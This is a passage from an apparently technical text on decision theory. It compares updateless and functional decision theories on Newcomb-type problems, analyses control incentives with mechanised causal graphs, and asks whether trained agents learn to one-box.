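| Updateful functional | E[U \| do(D), O], logical | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | E[U \| Π] | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | E[U \| do(Π)] | One-box | One-box | Defect |
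| Functional | E[U \| do(Π)], logical | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

The updateless causal row shows that one-boxing doesn't require a logical notion of causation, because changing the agent's decision rule before the prediction physically changes the prediction. The logical notion matters in the twin dilemma, where physically changing one machine's rule leaves the other machine unchanged. An analyst who wants to avoid logical causation could use the updateless evidential theory, which MacDermott and colleagues consider an adequate substitute in most cases. But that theory conditions on Π, so it is undefined for rules the agent is certain it does not follow.

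In the transparent problem, an agent that would two-box if it saw a full box almost always sees an empty one. If the predictor is 99% accurate, this agent averages 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent that would leave the $1,000 behind if the box were full, but take it otherwise, averages $990,010.

The notation also shows why a prediction should depend on the decision rule rather than the decision. Suppose the predictor claims to foresee what the agent will do after seeing the box, and the agent's rule is to one-box only if the box is empty. Every prediction is then wrong. In the graph, the prediction and the decision affect each other, which creates a loop. Drawing the arrow to the prediction from Π instead removes the loop, because the predictor can correctly foresee from the rule what the agent would do if it saw a full box.

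Using a mechanised graph can also change which incentives we attribute to an agent. The usual path criterion finds no instrumental control incentive on the prediction in Newcomb's problem, because no path runs from the decision D to the prediction. Kenton and colleagues' warning applies here, since a mechanism other than a policy depends on another mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using mechanised graphs to analyse the incentives of agents that follow other decision theories, but do not do so themselves. One way is to start the path at the decision rule Π instead of D. With a perfect predictor, the best rule is to one-box, which pays $1,000,000. If we keep that decision but set the prediction to what it would have been under a two-boxing rule, the payoff falls to zero, so an agent that selects whole rules has an incentive to control the prediction.

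Whether a trained agent one-boxes or two-boxes depends on how training selects its behaviour. Suppose a predictor with 99% accuracy runs a copy of the current policy in every training episode. If training compares whole policies by their average reward, one-boxing earns $990,000 and two-boxing earns $11,000, so the agent will learn to one-box. If training instead compares actions by occasional random exploration, which the predictor cannot foresee, two-boxing earns $1,000 more whatever the current policy is, so the agent will learn to two-box and will earn $11,000 on average.
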